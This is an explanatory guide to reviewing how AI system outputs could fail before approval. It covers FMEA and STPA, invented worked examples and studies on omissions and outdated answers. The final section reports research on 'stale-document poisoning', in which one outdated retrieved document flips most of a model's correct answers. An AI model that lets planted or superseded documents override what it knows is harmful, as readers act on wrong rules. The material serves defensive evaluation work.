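# Reviewing how an AI system's outputs could fail before approving it for use

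## What a failure-mode review is

A failure-mode review is a structured examination of how a system's outputs could fail, what would follow and what evidence there is, done to inform an approval decision. An organisation does one before it lets staff or the public rely on an AI system. For example, a clinic might do one before it files machine-written summaries of patients' records. The reviewers list the specific ways an output could be wrong or harmful in that use, which are called failure modes. For each one, they work out the effect, meaning what happens to people or the organisation if nobody catches the failure. They also record the controls, meaning anything that prevents a failure, catches it or limits its effect. The findings go to the approver, a named person or body that either accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains once the controls are in place) and permits use, or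 refuses.

The review comes from an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes the method as listing the functions of a system or the steps of a process, identifying how each can go wrong, and then identifying the impact and the cause. The study itself started from public reports of past incidents, but a reviewer has no incident yet and has to imagine one.

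### One row of the worksheet

The working document is a table with one row for each failure mode. Layouts differ between industries, but *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual columns, and most of them suit AI outputs with little change. The row below, shown vertically to fit the page, is for an invented company that uses an AI model to summarise its recorded meetings. Colleagues who missed a meeting act on the summary. The ratings are also invented and run from 1 to 10.

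| Column | What goes in it | Entry for this row |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | How the output falls short | The summary leaves out a deadline that the meeting agreed |
| Cause | Why that happens | Somebody mentioned the deadline once, in passing, late in a long recording |
| Effect | What follows if nobody notices | An absent colleague misses the deadline and the company loses a contract |
| Existing controls | What already stands in the way | The chair reads the summary before it goes out |
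| Severity | How bad the effect is | 7 |
| Occurrence | How often the failure happens | 4 |
| Detection | How likely the failure is to escape notice | 8 |
| Action | What to change | A script lists every date in the transcript that the summary lacks, and the chair checks the list |
| Owner | Who answers for the action | The office manager |

Failure mode, cause and effect are easy to confuse. Perreault and colleagues use "failure mode" only for the unacceptable behaviour itself and "cause" for whatever went wrong inside the system. So "the model is unreliable" is not a failure mode, because it doesn't specify an output or how it falls short, and "we lose a contract" is an effect. The distinction helps when reviewers consider controls. A better prompt addresses the cause, while the chair's reading can only catch the failure after it has happened.

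The detection scale runs backwards, so 10 means that the failure is hardest to notice. This row gets an 8 even though a person reads every summary, because the chair can't tell from a tidy summary that a line is missing. Reviewers rate severity as if the failure has happened. In the sample row that Perreault and colleagues print, a design change lowers occurrence from 5 to 1 and detection from 10 to 1, while severity stays at 10. Reviewers commonly multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN) and sort the rows by it.

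There is some reason to take the owner column seriously. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had four language models propose failure modes for an automated radiotherapy planning tool. The top-ranked new ones concerned unclear roles and accountability, and an action without an owner is a small failure of the same sort.

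### Where the method came from

Perreault and colleagues trace FMEA to a procedure that the US military published in 1949. Engineers had previously relied on tests to find faults in a finished design. With the new procedure, they predicted failures, rated them and dealt with the worst while the design could still be changed. NASA issued a version for the Apollo programme in 1966, and civil aviation had its own a year later. Carmakers adopted the method in the 1970s. Some writers credit Ford with creating FMEA in 1977, but Barsalou (2024) points out in *75 Years of FMEAs* that both Ford and Toyota were already using it by then. Medical device makers also adopted it, partly to anticipate mistakes people make when operating a device.

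The fullest military statement of the method is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). A failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) consists of an FMEA followed by a criticality analysis, which ranks each failure mode by its severity and probability together. For systems too complex to analyse part by part, the standard describes a "functional" approach, in which engineers list the outputs and analyse how each could fail. A review of AI outputs applies this functional approach to software, which the standard expressly excludes.

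In the standard's foreword, the Department of Defense writes that the greatest criticism of these analyses was that they did little to improve designs, chiefly because they were done late and in isolation from the design work. Requiring suppliers to follow the standard did not solve the problem. Perreault and colleagues recount how McKinney, in 1991, examined analyses from nine suppliers on a radar system, all of them bound by the standard. Every analysis had some of the same seven deficiencies, and one supplier's had all seven. A completed worksheet is therefore weak evidence that anyone has thought hard about failure.

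As late as 2020, Raji, Smart and colleagues wrote in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied FMEA to the ethical risks of AI systems in production, and they built it into their own audit procedure. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) found several proposals for using FMEA on fairness and other social failures, but no study of what working machine-learning practitioners thought of it. More recent work is more concrete. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists twelve AI failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses severity classes adapted from FMEA to sort the warnings from a system that is already running. In a test on synthetic audit documents, the rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210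 to automatic tracking. That leaves people far fewer findings to review, but a synthetic test cannot establish that the rules would pick the right ones in a real audit office.

### Why AI outputs are harder to review than machine parts

A machine part fails in a few known ways. Published failure data for relays, for instance, list three: the relay fails to trip (55 per cent of failures), trips when it should not (26 per cent) or shorts (19 per cent). An engineer can copy these into three rows and be nearly done. No such table exists for a language model, whose output is open-ended. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes of applications built on language models. One of them, a collapse in performance caused by cost-cutting, is not among the twelve that Pan and colleagues give. The 1980 standard offers a checklist of typical failure conditions, such as premature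 operation, intermittent operation and loss of output. On that checklist, a prompt, well-written summary that contains a false statement would have to go under "degraded output" or "other".

Outputs also vary from run to run. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) notes that even minor changes in a prompt's wording or formatting can alter the result considerably. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring how often all of several repeated attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, a system that gets a task right nine times in ten will get it right five times in a row only about 59 per cent of the time. An average over many tasks can also hide where a system fails. Boston and colleagues describe a system with 87 per cent mean accuracy that could be dependable on routine cases but erratic on complex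 ones, where most of the risk lies.

A worn bearing makes a noise, but a language model can put wrong information in a fluent and convincing explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that this makes the error harder to recognise. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gives an example in which an AI summary of a patient's records described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" where the notes had "moderate". The sentence reads equally well with either word, but the treatment may differ.

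Omissions are harder to spot, because there is no wrong word to notice. In 147 sets of comments, the ten physicians in the same study reported missing or confusing information more often than invented content, and they could report only the gaps they noticed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that did not depend on busy readers. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from work on machine-written clinical notes, and the omission rate was 3.45 per cent, compared with 1.47 per cent for invented content.

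An output is right or wrong only relative to a use. Raji and colleagues observe that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with drastically different risks. Boston and colleagues similarly separate quality from suitability, because an answer can be accurate and still ignore the auditor's instructions or skip a check that the job requires. A reviewer therefore can't usefully answer "how often is the model wrong?" until somebody has written down who will read the output and what they will do next.

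The last difficulty is in FMEA itself, because the classic method has the analyst treat each failure as the only one in the system. Pan and colleagues describe a case where this assumption is wrong. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guidance page from Australia's national science agency, recommends the method for AI but warns that it can miss complex, system-wide failures like this one.

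The Department of Defense partly allowed for the problem by requiring the analyst to consider a second failure in combination with any first failure that the operator cannot detect. That exception for machine parts ought to be the normal case for AI outputs, which so often look fine when they are wrong. Failures can also hide one another. Boston and colleagues planted errors in documents that they fed to an early-stage auditing system with known defects in how its parts fitted together. Their monitors could not tell these documents from the clean ones, because the system's larger defects masked the effects of the planted errors. A second AI model is not a safe checker by default either, since Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

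### How the review differs from related exercises

Several other exercises produce documents that look like a failure-mode review, and an organisation may already have one or two of them. None can replace a review, though most can supply evidence for one.

A benchmark measures what a system can do, using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that usually counts all errors alike. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do quite different things.

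In a red-team exercise, testers attack the system as a hostile user might, looking for rare and severe failures. They may well find failure modes that belong on the worksheet, but one successful attack is not enough to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the same failure.

A failure-mode review starts from the system's outputs and covers only what happens when they go wrong or somebody misuses them. It differs from an impact assessment, which starts from people and communities and covers how the system might change their lives, for better or worse, including when every output is correct.

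An audit is an independent check of whether a product or process conforms to rules, standards or stated principles. A system can conform to all of them and still fail in a way they don't cover. Some audits, such as the one Raji and colleagues designed, include a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that people writing a safety case look for the minimum evidence that would support the claim of safety and do not try to map every way the system could fail. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it is not. A failure-mode review looks for ways the system could fail, and its findings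 can go into a safety case as evidence.

### Five kinds of failure and the order of the work

Five kinds of failure account for much of what can go wrong with an AI system's outputs, and the invented meeting summaries could contain all five.

- **Out-of-date output** was once correct but no longer is. The summary names a project leader who has since left.
- **Incomplete output** leaves out something its reader needed in order to act well, like the missing deadline.
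- **Biased output** has errors, or treats people in ways, that differ unjustifiably between groups. The system drops more of what is said by colleagues with a foreign accent.
- **Overconfident output** conveys more certainty than its accuracy warrants. The board leaned towards a plan, and the summary has it "approved".
- **Misuse** is use of an output outside the intended use, whether by mistake or on purpose. A manager counts how often each name appears in the summaries and puts the totals into staff appraisals.

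A reviewer who looks only for errors in the text will not catch misuse, because the summaries may be perfectly accurate.

The review begins with a written statement of the intended use, covering who uses the outputs, for what, and with what checks. The reviewers list what could go wrong in that use and look for signs of each of the five kinds of failure. They rate the consequences, then estimate how often each failure occurs and how often somebody catches it. They use these ratings to rank the failures and choose which controls to add, and the approver decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. That decision applies only to the system the reviewers examined. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, the prompt or the workflow changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

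## Defining the use and listing what could go wrong

### Writing down the intended use

Makers of medical devices in the United States have to show that a design meets its intended use, and Raji and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They give the example of a tongue depressor, which is hard to tell from an ice-lolly stick without a stated use, such as moving the tongue aside so that a clinician can examine the area around it. The stated use also determines how much scrutiny a device gets. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class, while a deep brain implant is in the highest.

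In an invented example, a city housing office runs a rent support scheme, which pays part of the rent for tenants on low incomes. An AI assistant drafts 10,000 letters a month to these tenants, and caseworkers read the drafts and send them. The scheme's rules change every quarter, so about 30,000 letters go out under each version.

The project team's first attempt at an intended use is "The assistant helps staff with correspondence". A reviewer can do nothing with that, because it covers any letter, any reader and any amount of checking. A usable version is longer:

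Caseworkers in the rent support team use the assistant to draft letters to tenants. The letters explain a decision a caseworker has already made, ask for missing documents or answer a question about the rules. A caseworker compares every draft with the tenant's file and the current rules, corrects it and sends it. Nobody uses the assistant to decide who qualifies or how much to pay.

Each sentence makes a checkable claim. If caseworkers only skim the drafts on busy afternoons, the third sentence is false, and the reviewers need to know that before they count the caseworker as a control. Raji and colleagues cite work by Angèle Christin, who found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and in web journalism, so it helps to ask a few caseworkers how they expect to use the assistant before anyone signs the statement. The check for misuse covers the uses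 that the last sentence rules out.

### Drawing the boundary

The next step is to decide what counts as "the system". In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) draw the boundary around the parts that the people building or running it have some control over. They compare this to builders repairing a roof, who can put a safety fence around that roof but not around the neighbour's.

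For the housing office, the boundary takes in five parts, and a failure can begin in any of them.

| Part | What it is here | A failure that could begin there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model, which the office rents from a supplier | It states a rule that does not exist |
| Instructions | The standing text that tells the model how to write the letters | They ask for short letters, so drafts drop the appeal deadline |
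| Retrieved documents | The rules and the tenant's file, which the software fetches for each letter | Last quarter's rules are still in the folder |
| Interface | The screen on which a caseworker sees the draft | It shows the draft without the rule behind it |
| Human checker | The caseworker | She approves a draft because the last hundred were fine |

Testing the model alone would reveal only the first of these. The office can't alter the model, but it can choose another one or refuse an update, so the model belongs inside the boundary. Tenants, landlords and advice charities are outside it, but the review still has to cover what happens to them because most of the effects fall on them.

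In the interviews for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, a research scientist said it was "very difficult" to get people to write down a model of the entire system. Often no single person knows all of it. At the housing office, the supplier knows the model, a contractor wrote the instructions, and the folder of rules belongs to a policy officer who may never have heard of the project.

### Who should be in the room

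The people who built the assistant know how it ought to behave, but Raji and colleagues, following Nancy Leveson, warn that designers form an idealised picture of a system before its release and that users have a different one. Both pictures can matter when diagnosing a failure. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a flight simulator in Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. An engineer looking only at the pedals might have ordered stronger ones or blamed the pilots. But a real aircraft's nose dips slightly as the plane comes to a stop. The simulator left this out, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to, and the remedy was to fix the software.

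Similarly, affected people notice failures because they are there when the output takes effect. A developer may read "you may wish to send further evidence" as polite and accurate, but a tenant who reads English as a second language may conclude that she doesn't have to send anything, and lose her support. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and marginalised groups in the review because developers build in assumptions they may not know they hold. They also suggest asking reviewers, after a first assessment, whether they might have reason to regret it later.

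Practitioners mostly accept the case for involving outsiders but find it hard to do. In the same interviews, an AI ethicist admitted that their team had blind spots and was imposing "an American lens" on systems for the whole world. A product manager said the people with the right expertise are usually on other teams, and finding them and explaining the project takes time and money. The case for outsiders rests more on argument and experience than on measurement, since neither source compares the lists teams produce with and without them.

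The housing office could invite an experienced caseworker and a new one, the policy officer who handles rule changes, an engineer from the supplier, an adviser from a tenants' charity and a few tenants who have received such letters. It should pay the tenants for their time. It should also ask everyone to list what could go wrong before showing them the project team's list, because people who have seen a list tend to comment on it instead of thinking of other problems.

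### An audit with the list near the start

Raji and colleagues combine these preparations with the list of failures and the later tests in a five-stage internal audit. They illustrate it with an invented consultancy, Company X, and two invented clients. One wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Smile detector | Child-abuse screening tool |
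|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Examine the intended use, similar systems and likely social impact | The worst outcome looks like an excluded or unhappy customer | A poor model could lead to a death or split up a family |
| Mapping | Find out who is involved, interview them and begin the FMEA | It fails more often for autistic people and for people whose culture treats smiling differently | False alarms swamp staff and separate families, and missed cases leave children in danger |
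| Artifact collection | Gather the documents on data and model | 77.8 per cent of the people in the training photos are 45 or younger | Raji and colleagues give no example |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures on the list | Confusing images confirm that some groups get worse results | Varied test profiles show whether the model has learned links with race or income |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and plan changes | Retrain on more varied photos, make the automatic trigger opt-in, then go ahead | Pause the project or cancel it |

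The smile detector is the more instructive case because it looks harmless. The auditors identify at the mapping stage, before any testing, which customers it would exclude by thinking about who smiles and when. The testers then use the list of possible failures to decide what to test, and they add their results to it.

Both cases are hypothetical, so they show how the audit should run but not that a real company would cancel a lucrative contract afterwards. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

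### Walking through the workflow

The simplest way to build the list is to write down the steps of the work and ask how each could go wrong. At the housing office, a caseworker chooses a type of letter, the software fetches the rules and the tenant's file, and the model writes a draft. The caseworker then corrects the draft and sends it, and the tenant reads the letter and acts on it.

People tend to stop at the first failure they think of, so analysts use guide words to push them further. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, asked of each step whether it could fail completely, work only in part, do too much or do something unintended. Applied to the step in which the software fetches the rules, these four prompts give four different failures:

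- It fetches nothing, and the model writes from memory.
- It fetches the main rule without the exceptions.
- It fetches the rules of another benefit as well, and the draft mixes the two.
- It fetches last quarter's version.

Rismani and colleagues studied text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then did an FMEA on each of three scopes, or portions of the work. She found 22 failure modes in the preparation of training data, 14 in the product that combined the model with its filters, and 11 in a filmmaker's use of it to sketch scenes for a client. She found one of these failure modes by asking how a filter for non-English text might fail. It could remove new English words, or words that a particular social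 group uses, and the model then couldn't draw what artists from that group meant. The team knew of no earlier discussion of this failure. The analysis needed no detailed knowledge of the model, which is encouraging for an office that rents one.

A walk-through covers only the steps that someone has written down, though. If caseworkers paste drafts into emails to save time, reviewers will miss this unless someone mentions it. Several practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* also noticed that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people and the system interact.

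Developers can apply the same technique to building a model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides that process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after launch, and includes a worksheet filled in with typical failures and remedies for each. Outdated data, for example, is listed as a possible failure in each of the first three steps. A team can start from this worksheet instead of a blank page, and the paper suggests using it as a checklist.

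Some of its remedies don't suit the failures they are meant to address. For delays that leave a model training on outdated information, for instance, it recommends checking the data's integrity, accuracy and completeness, but a superseded set of rent rules could pass all three checks. A team that copied this row would have no effective control against outdated data. Schmitt and colleagues left demonstrating the benefits to future work. The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), reports applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It also adds a "Step Zero" before the work on data, where the first version began. In this step, the team defines the problem and analyses hazards in the whole system.

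The supplier controls most of the eleven steps, so the housing office can do little about them except ask for the supplier's completed worksheet. The office can do more about the steps for collecting and checking data, because it does something similar every quarter when it loads the new rules.

### Prompts from a taxonomy and from past incidents

A taxonomy is a ready-made list of kinds of failure or harm. Rismani and colleagues showed one to the artists in their workshops before discussing what could go wrong. The housing office can use the five kinds of output failure (out-of-date, incomplete, biased, overconfident and misused) in the same way, and going through them takes about an hour. Doing so will prompt discussion of subjects that nobody in the room would have raised, either because the subject is awkward or because it has never affected them.

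The weakness of prompting reviewers with a taxonomy of failures is that they answer the prompt and stop. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions in checklists for this reason. Reviewers can easily answer "no" to "Could the letters be biased?", but "Which tenants would get a worse letter than their neighbours, and why?" requires a substantive answer, and may lead them to the tenants whose files are mostly scanned handwriting. Even a good question won't bring up a kind of failure that is missing from the taxonomy.

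Past incidents are hard to dismiss as far-fetched. Raji and colleagues have auditors look for similar systems inside the organisation, at competitors and in neighbouring industries. The housing office can also use its own file of complaints and successful appeals about letters written by human caseworkers. If caseworkers often forgot to mention the hardship fund, the assistant may be imitating old letters that leave it out.

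But incident records are a biased sample of failures. Practitioners in the interview study said they had no rigorous way to find harms after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. A tenant who never learns that she was entitled to more money, for example, doesn't complain. Rismani and colleagues also point out that companies tend to keep failures of their internal processes confidential. A search of published cases will therefore find many offensive pictures but very few internal failures, such as late emails between departments.

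### Looking for unsafe interactions

A car rental company in Washington State once fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. This worked until customers took the cars on a ferry, where they moved with their engines off and were disabled. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas, who tell this story, ask which component of the car had failed, and none had.

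System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for anticipating accidents of this sort. Analysts look for unsafe interactions, including those between parts that all work as intended, and treat people and organisations as parts of the system. Thomas (2020) sets out the method's four steps in teaching slides.

To define the purpose, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent, meaning damage to something that somebody values. They also name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. For the housing office, one loss is that a tenant misses out on money she is owed, and one hazard is that she has a letter that states the wrong rules.

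The review includes drawing the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what directs what, and what information comes back. The policy officer loads rules into the assistant, and the caseworker decides whether each draft goes out. Information should also come back to them, for example when a tenant complains that a letter was wrong. If complaints go to a separate department that doesn't know about the assistant, the diagram will have a gap where that information should return.

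**Reviewers can look for unsafe control actions.** Thomas (2013) lists four ways an instruction can be hazardous. The table applies them to one action at the housing office, loading the new rules.

| How the action is unsafe | What happens at the housing office |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when safety requires it | The policy officer updates the public website and forgets the assistant |
| Somebody takes an unsafe version of it | She loads the consultation draft in place of the final rules |
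| It comes too early or too late | She loads the rules a week early, and letters apply them before they are in force |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The upload breaks off halfway, leaving new payment rates beside old exceptions |

A review should explain how each failure could happen. STPA calls these explanations loss scenarios. Suppose the policy officer loads the rules early because she believes the assistant will hold them back until their start date. It has no such feature, so the model follows its instructions and applies rules that are genuine but not yet in force. The caseworker checks the letter against the same folder and finds that everything matches, so the tenant gets a wrong letter. A worksheet that covers only model failures would probably miss this, but a screen showing each rule's start date would prevent it.

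Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, while using much less time and far fewer resources. Teikari makes a more limited claim in a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, writing that in some systems STPA found faults that the traditional methods had missed.

The text-to-image study allows a closer comparison of the two methods because its lead author applied both to the same three scopes, using the same interviews and workshops.

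| Scope | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, and each analysis took between 10 and 12 hours, so this study does not support the claim that STPA takes less effort. The methods differed in the kinds of problems they found. Both identified the problem with the filter that removes new English words. Only STPA identified the problem of the team responsible for ethical requirements handing them over too late for the engineers to use. STPA also found that missing feedback left the product team unable to see what the filter on finished images was doing.

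The comparison is limited because the entries are not equivalent units and the same analyst applied both methods, so work on one could have influenced the other. The team also could not check which predicted failures would occur. Still, the housing office risks a late handover between departments every quarter, which is a good reason to spend a day on STPA there.

The method seems to carry over to quite different systems. Rismani and colleagues later applied it to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and text-to-image tools, and concluded that its main concepts hold for AI with some adaptation. However, it does not estimate how often anything happens, and an ethicist in the interview study objected that a diagram of control and feedback has to simplify social relations. Neither STPA nor FMEA can settle whether a system should exist. The interview study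 gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make the software slightly safer, but would not address the objection to automating that judgement at all.

Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA before FMEA because changing how the parts of a system work together is harder than changing one part. They suggest having the people who run the process do the FMEA and someone with a view across teams do the STPA.

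### Asking language models

A language model can list possible failures in seconds, and two studies from radiation oncology tested how useful such lists are. Nair and colleagues studied a tool that plans radiotherapy and outlines organs on scans. Experts had already analysed it twice, finding 68 possible failure modes in one type of plan and later 290 across a wider workflow. Each member of a team that included medical physicists, software developers and quality assurance engineers then prompted a language model of their choice to look for failures the experts might have missed.

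The models proposed 190 possible failures. The team threw out 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses did not contain. Only three of these scored above 125, the threshold the team took from an earlier study. The highest, at 360, was a user skipping the manual quality check because the tool seems to have done it already. The next two were staff each assuming that somebody else is checking, and a clinic in which nobody has the job of checking the outlines.

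The failures described as new may not all be new. The earlier experts had already listed "necessary physics QA not performed" (QA is quality assurance). The team counts the skipped check as a separate failure because its cause is confusion about roles, whereas the experts had described too much trust in automation. The team also discarded a suggestion about staff hesitating to raise concerns, as too vague or implausible to use, but at the housing office, a new caseworker's fear of questioning a draft would be well worth listing. The study can't establish that the models did better than a second human attempt would have, because no group of experts spent the same hours looking again without a model.

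The models were much worse at scoring. Their average risk priority number was 110, against the experts' 36, mainly because they rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. They also ranked the failures differently. The study reports a concordance index of 0.53, which means the models and the experts agreed on which of two randomly chosen failures was riskier about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models tested included ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer systems may do better, but a reviewer would need evidence of that before letting one set priorities.

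Two groups of users in South Africa then looked at the ten highest-scoring failures. They thought several were unlikely in their clinics, where named staff already do the checks. They agreed that people could become complacent if they believed the tool "has already checked everything", and they raised a practical concern that someone could export the wrong plan by accident. Their comments helped to distinguish plausible failures from those that were only possible, which the models had not done.

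The other study, *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology* by Faught, Klages and colleagues, considered a use much closer to the housing office's. A language model would advise medical physicists on clinical decisions by drawing on policies and professional guidelines. Six physicists each listed ways it could fail, naming 22 in total. A language model with access to 32 professional reports listed ten, six of which were already on the physicists' list. The model's scores were more useful here, because for the six shared failures they always fell on the same side of the 125 threshold as the physicists' scores.

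It makes sense to use a language model as one more source of possible failures to consider, after people have made their own lists. Much of its output will repeat what they have, and somebody has to go through the rest. The tool itself also needs some supervision. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to software that uses language models to run STPA, and found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors. The housing office should at least record which model it used, when, and with what prompt.

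### When the list is long enough

No list of possible failures is complete. The list for the radiotherapy tool had 68 entries, then 290, then another 79, and the last batch still included a failure with a score of 360. The number of rows is also a poor measure of completeness, because a reviewer can double it by splitting "wrong payment rate" into one row for each rate.

Faught and colleagues' results show why one person's list is too short. Half of the 22 failures were each identified by only one of the six physicists. The only failure all six identified was the model's limited ability to handle updates to policies and procedures. If the hospital had asked just one physicist, that is the only failure it could have been sure of getting. The housing office could have the same problem with updates, since its rules change quarterly.

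The model's list also allows a rough estimate of what the physicists missed. They had thought of six of its ten failures. If those ten were a fair sample of everything that could go wrong, the physicists' 22 would be about 60 per cent of the total:

22 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 37

The two lists together contain 26 failures, so about 11 would remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because obvious failures turn up on everybody's list and make the overlap larger than it would be in a fair sample. A review team can do the same calculation with two lists made separately. A small overlap is a strong sign that the team has stopped too soon, while a large one is only weak reassurance.

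Reviewers should first check every step of the workflow against the guide words, every control action against the four questions, and the whole system against the five kinds of failure. After that, they can reasonably stop listing failures when a new contributor adds nothing that requires another control or test.

Suppose the adviser from the tenants' charity comes last and points out that a letter might give the phone number of an office that has closed. The list already has a row for superseded documents in the folder, and the same check would catch both problems, so her example goes into that row. Then she describes a tenant who has fled a violent partner. The assistant copies the tenant's new address from the file into the text of a letter sent to the old address, where the partner still lives. No row covers this failure, and nothing in the design would prevent it. The office needs another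 round, and this time it should probably ask her who else to invite.

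## Checking for out-of-date and incomplete outputs

Once the housing office has listed the possible failures, it has to find out which of them happen. In the invented example, the reviewers have the assistant draft 600 letters and mark each draft before a caseworker corrects it. They find 28 wrong drafts. Twelve of the 600 (2 per cent) apply an out-of-date rule, ten (1.7 per cent) leave out something the tenant needed, and six (1 per cent) are wrong for other reasons. A sample of 600 leaves some uncertainty around each percentage.

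Some draft letters could count as either out of date or incomplete. For example, a draft that leaves out an exception that took effect this quarter is incomplete because it relies on an old version of the rule. The reviewers count each draft once, under the cause the office would have to fix, so they would count this one as out of date.

They also need an answer key with dates in it. The key should come from the policy officer's record of what changed and when, not from the assistant's own folder, which may hold the old rules. Published test sets can be out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes cases where a model's answer matches current information on the web but not the test's outdated answer, so a correct answer is marked wrong.

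### Where an old answer comes from

An out-of-date output can have four causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. The "store" in the table is the collection of documents the software searches for each letter.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the rule before it changed | Ask it, without any documents, questions whose answers changed on a known date | Stop it writing rules from memory |
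| The store contains an old document | Audit the age of every document, and draft the same letter from the old and new versions | Remove the document or give it an end date |
| The search ranks a superseded document above the current one | Put both versions in the store and record which one the software fetches | Select the version first, then search within it |
| The world changed after the test | Repeat the test after each change, with a new answer key | Retest on a schedule |

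The reviewers sort the twelve drafts by checking which documents the software fetched for each. If it fetched no relevant rule, the model wrote from memory. If it fetched last quarter's version, they check whether the current one was in the store. The fourth cause can't appear among the twelve because it begins only after the test.

### Old training data

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between two dated versions of a clinical guideline. Each question offered the current answer, the superseded answer, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the superseded answer 15.05 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 16.85 per cent. An ordinary mix of questions would probably produce fewer superseded answers, since every question here concerned a change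 and included the old answer as an option.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidance got newer, with no sharp drop at the model's cutoff date, when its training data ends. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in the training data than older guidance, which other texts have had years to cite. The model may therefore still give the old version of a rule that changed a year before the cutoff, and a reviewer who checks only for later changes could miss the error.

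*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes answers that were already out of date when the model was trained from answers that were correct then but have since changed. A reviewer can use this distinction when a supplier offers an upgrade. The newer model should reflect more of the recent changes, but it may still repeat answers that were already out of date when the older model was trained.

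The usual remedy is to have the software look things up. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of research tools, the effect on accuracy on current guidance ranged from a drop of 3.15 percentage points to a gain of 5.6. In one failure they examined, the tools found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model still answered wrongly. They attributed this mainly to conflicts between the sources. Looking things up only helps if somebody controls which sources the software can find.

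### Old documents in the store

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how much harm one outdated document can do. The researchers collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had changed. For each case, they prepared one document supporting the old answer and another supporting the new one. They first asked a model the questions with no document and kept only those it answered correctly. Then they added the outdated document and counted how many answers became wrong. Because the model had answered these questions correctly without the document, the document must have caused the errors.

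GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly without help. GPT-4o had answered 76 per cent of the recent medical questions correctly, so newer models do know more about recent changes. But knowing the right answer did little to protect GPT-5.5 from outdated information. When given one outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often an old document leads to wrong answers. When Ahmed and colleagues showed an old document to a Llama model and a Qwen model with no instruction to follow it, 30 and 37 per cent of their correct answers, respectively, became wrong. With an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the models had learned in training, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent. The housing office's instructions would naturally include a line like that. The line is sensible while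 the folder is current, because models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. The office would do better to fix the folder than to delete the line, because without it the assistant might be less likely to apply a local rule that was not in its training data.

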